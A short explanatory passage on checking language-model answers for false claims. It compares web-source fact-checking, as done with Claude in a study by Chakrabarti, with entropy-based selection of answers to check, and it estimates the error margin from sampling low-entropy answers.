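Checking each claim against web pages, as Claude did in Chakrabarti's study, doesn't depend on the tested model's confidence, so it can catch any false claim that available sources contradict. But the sources or the model reading them can be wrong, and Chakrabarti did not check Claude's labels against human labels.

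To limit the number of searches, a system might check only answers with high entropy. It would then never check "Sydney", a wrong answer with low entropy. Checking a random sample of low-entropy answers as well would show how common such errors are. If 3% of 200 checked answers were wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.
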